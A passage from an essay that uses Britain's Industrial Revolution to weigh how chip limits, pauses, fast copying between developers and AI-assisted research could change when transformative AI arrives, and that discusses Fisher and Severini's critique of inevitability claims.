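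If the British takeoff needed all four conditions, it was more fragile than any single explanation implies. Four independent conditions that each had a 50 per cent chance of being present would occur together only about 6 per cent of the time. Those low odds don't make AI less likely now, because all four conditions are already in place. But if AI also needs all four, a government could slow it by changing just one. In the example, the American pause would then cause the full 9-month delay and the chip limit the full 6-month delay, regardless of the probabilities assigned, compared with about 5 and 4 months in the first row of the table.

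If the conditions can replace one another, a chip limit would cause less delay than the 6 months that strict dependence implies. Chinese developers stay close behind American ones with far less computing power, which suggests that good methods can make up for missing chips to some extent. The conditions can probably replace one another only in part, and British history can't show how far, because coal, wages, laws and skills all changed together in a single country. Mokyr still asks whether there would have been an Industrial Revolution at all if Britain had failed to lead.

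### How AI differs from cotton

Leading AI developers say they are trying to build systems that can do most human work, whereas nobody in 1750 was trying to start an industrial revolution. If one method disappoints the developers, they look for another, which makes transformative AI more likely to arrive than an outcome nobody was pursuing.

A declared goal also makes AI easier to steer, because governments know whom to regulate. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, adds that governments now have tools for influencing technology that they lacked in the early nineteenth century.

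AI developers also copy one another far faster than cotton spinners did. Germany lagged Britain by 12 years, so a one-year pause by British spinners would have delayed the best spinning technology by the whole year. If the lag is three months, a one-year pause by the leader delays the best AI by only about three months, unless the follower depends on the leader. Fast copying makes the outcome more convergent, acting alone less useful, and an agreement more valuable. It also leaves individual companies with more influence over what form AI takes than over when it arrives. Amodei argues, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that how developers build AI "matters enormously" when many of them can build it.

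The third difference is that developers use AI to build AI, whereas a spinning jenny couldn't design a better jenny. Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, says that for years companies have used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. He thinks AI can't yet build its successor without human help but may be able to soon.

This feedback makes the arrival of transformative AI depend less on a few gifted researchers, so it too makes the outcome more convergent. It also makes being ahead matter more. If AI tripled the speed of research, a developer three months behind would be behind by what is now nine months of progress. Chips would become a stronger means of control, but governments would have less time to use them that way.

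### Fisher and Severini's objection

Perhaps all such estimates mainly reflect what their makers already believe about history. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, make this charge against the whole debate about AI's future. They divide participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Barnett and colleagues, who claim that AI's future is already written, would be strong transformationalists.

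Fisher and Severini argue that both camps rely on answers to three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence can exist outside living things, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold them back. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, but accelerates without an obvious limit if innovations multiply faster.

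Some forecasters have relied too heavily on a favourite curve. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams treated the repeated doubling of coal output as a general law and predicted that technological progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025. A century later Theodore Modis, who believes that growth usually levels off, expected internet use to stop at about 72 per cent of the population, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent.

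These examples also weaken the charge, because both forecasts proved wrong. Predictions can fail in ways that everyone can see, whatever their philosophy of history. A believer and a sceptic can likewise measure the same lag between two developers, or count the same chips. They can also work out whether using a machine saves money without deciding whether it is truly intelligent. Fisher and Severini report a sceptical argument that self-improving AI may be a mirage, but this is harder to defend now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading developers.

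The charge still applies in part to the estimate of delay. The probabilities for chips and knowledge are judgments, and using eighteenth-century Britain as a guide assumes that economies 250 years apart respond to similar pressures. The answer to the third question also changes the length of the delay. Suppose that a chip limit sets AI back by six months of progress, and that AI then advances twice as fast for unrelated reasons. Developers make up the lost progress in three months, so later milestones arrive three months late. If bottlenecks halve the speed instead, those milestones arrive a year late.

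Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. Fisher and Severini point out that companies and governments that think powerful AI is certain to come have a strong reason to get it first, and that their race may be what makes it certain. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar observation by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen. An estimate of delay could also be self-fulfilling. If American officials hear that a pause would gain only three months, they may conclude that restraint is pointless and never propose a joint limit to China, even though a joint limit could gain years.
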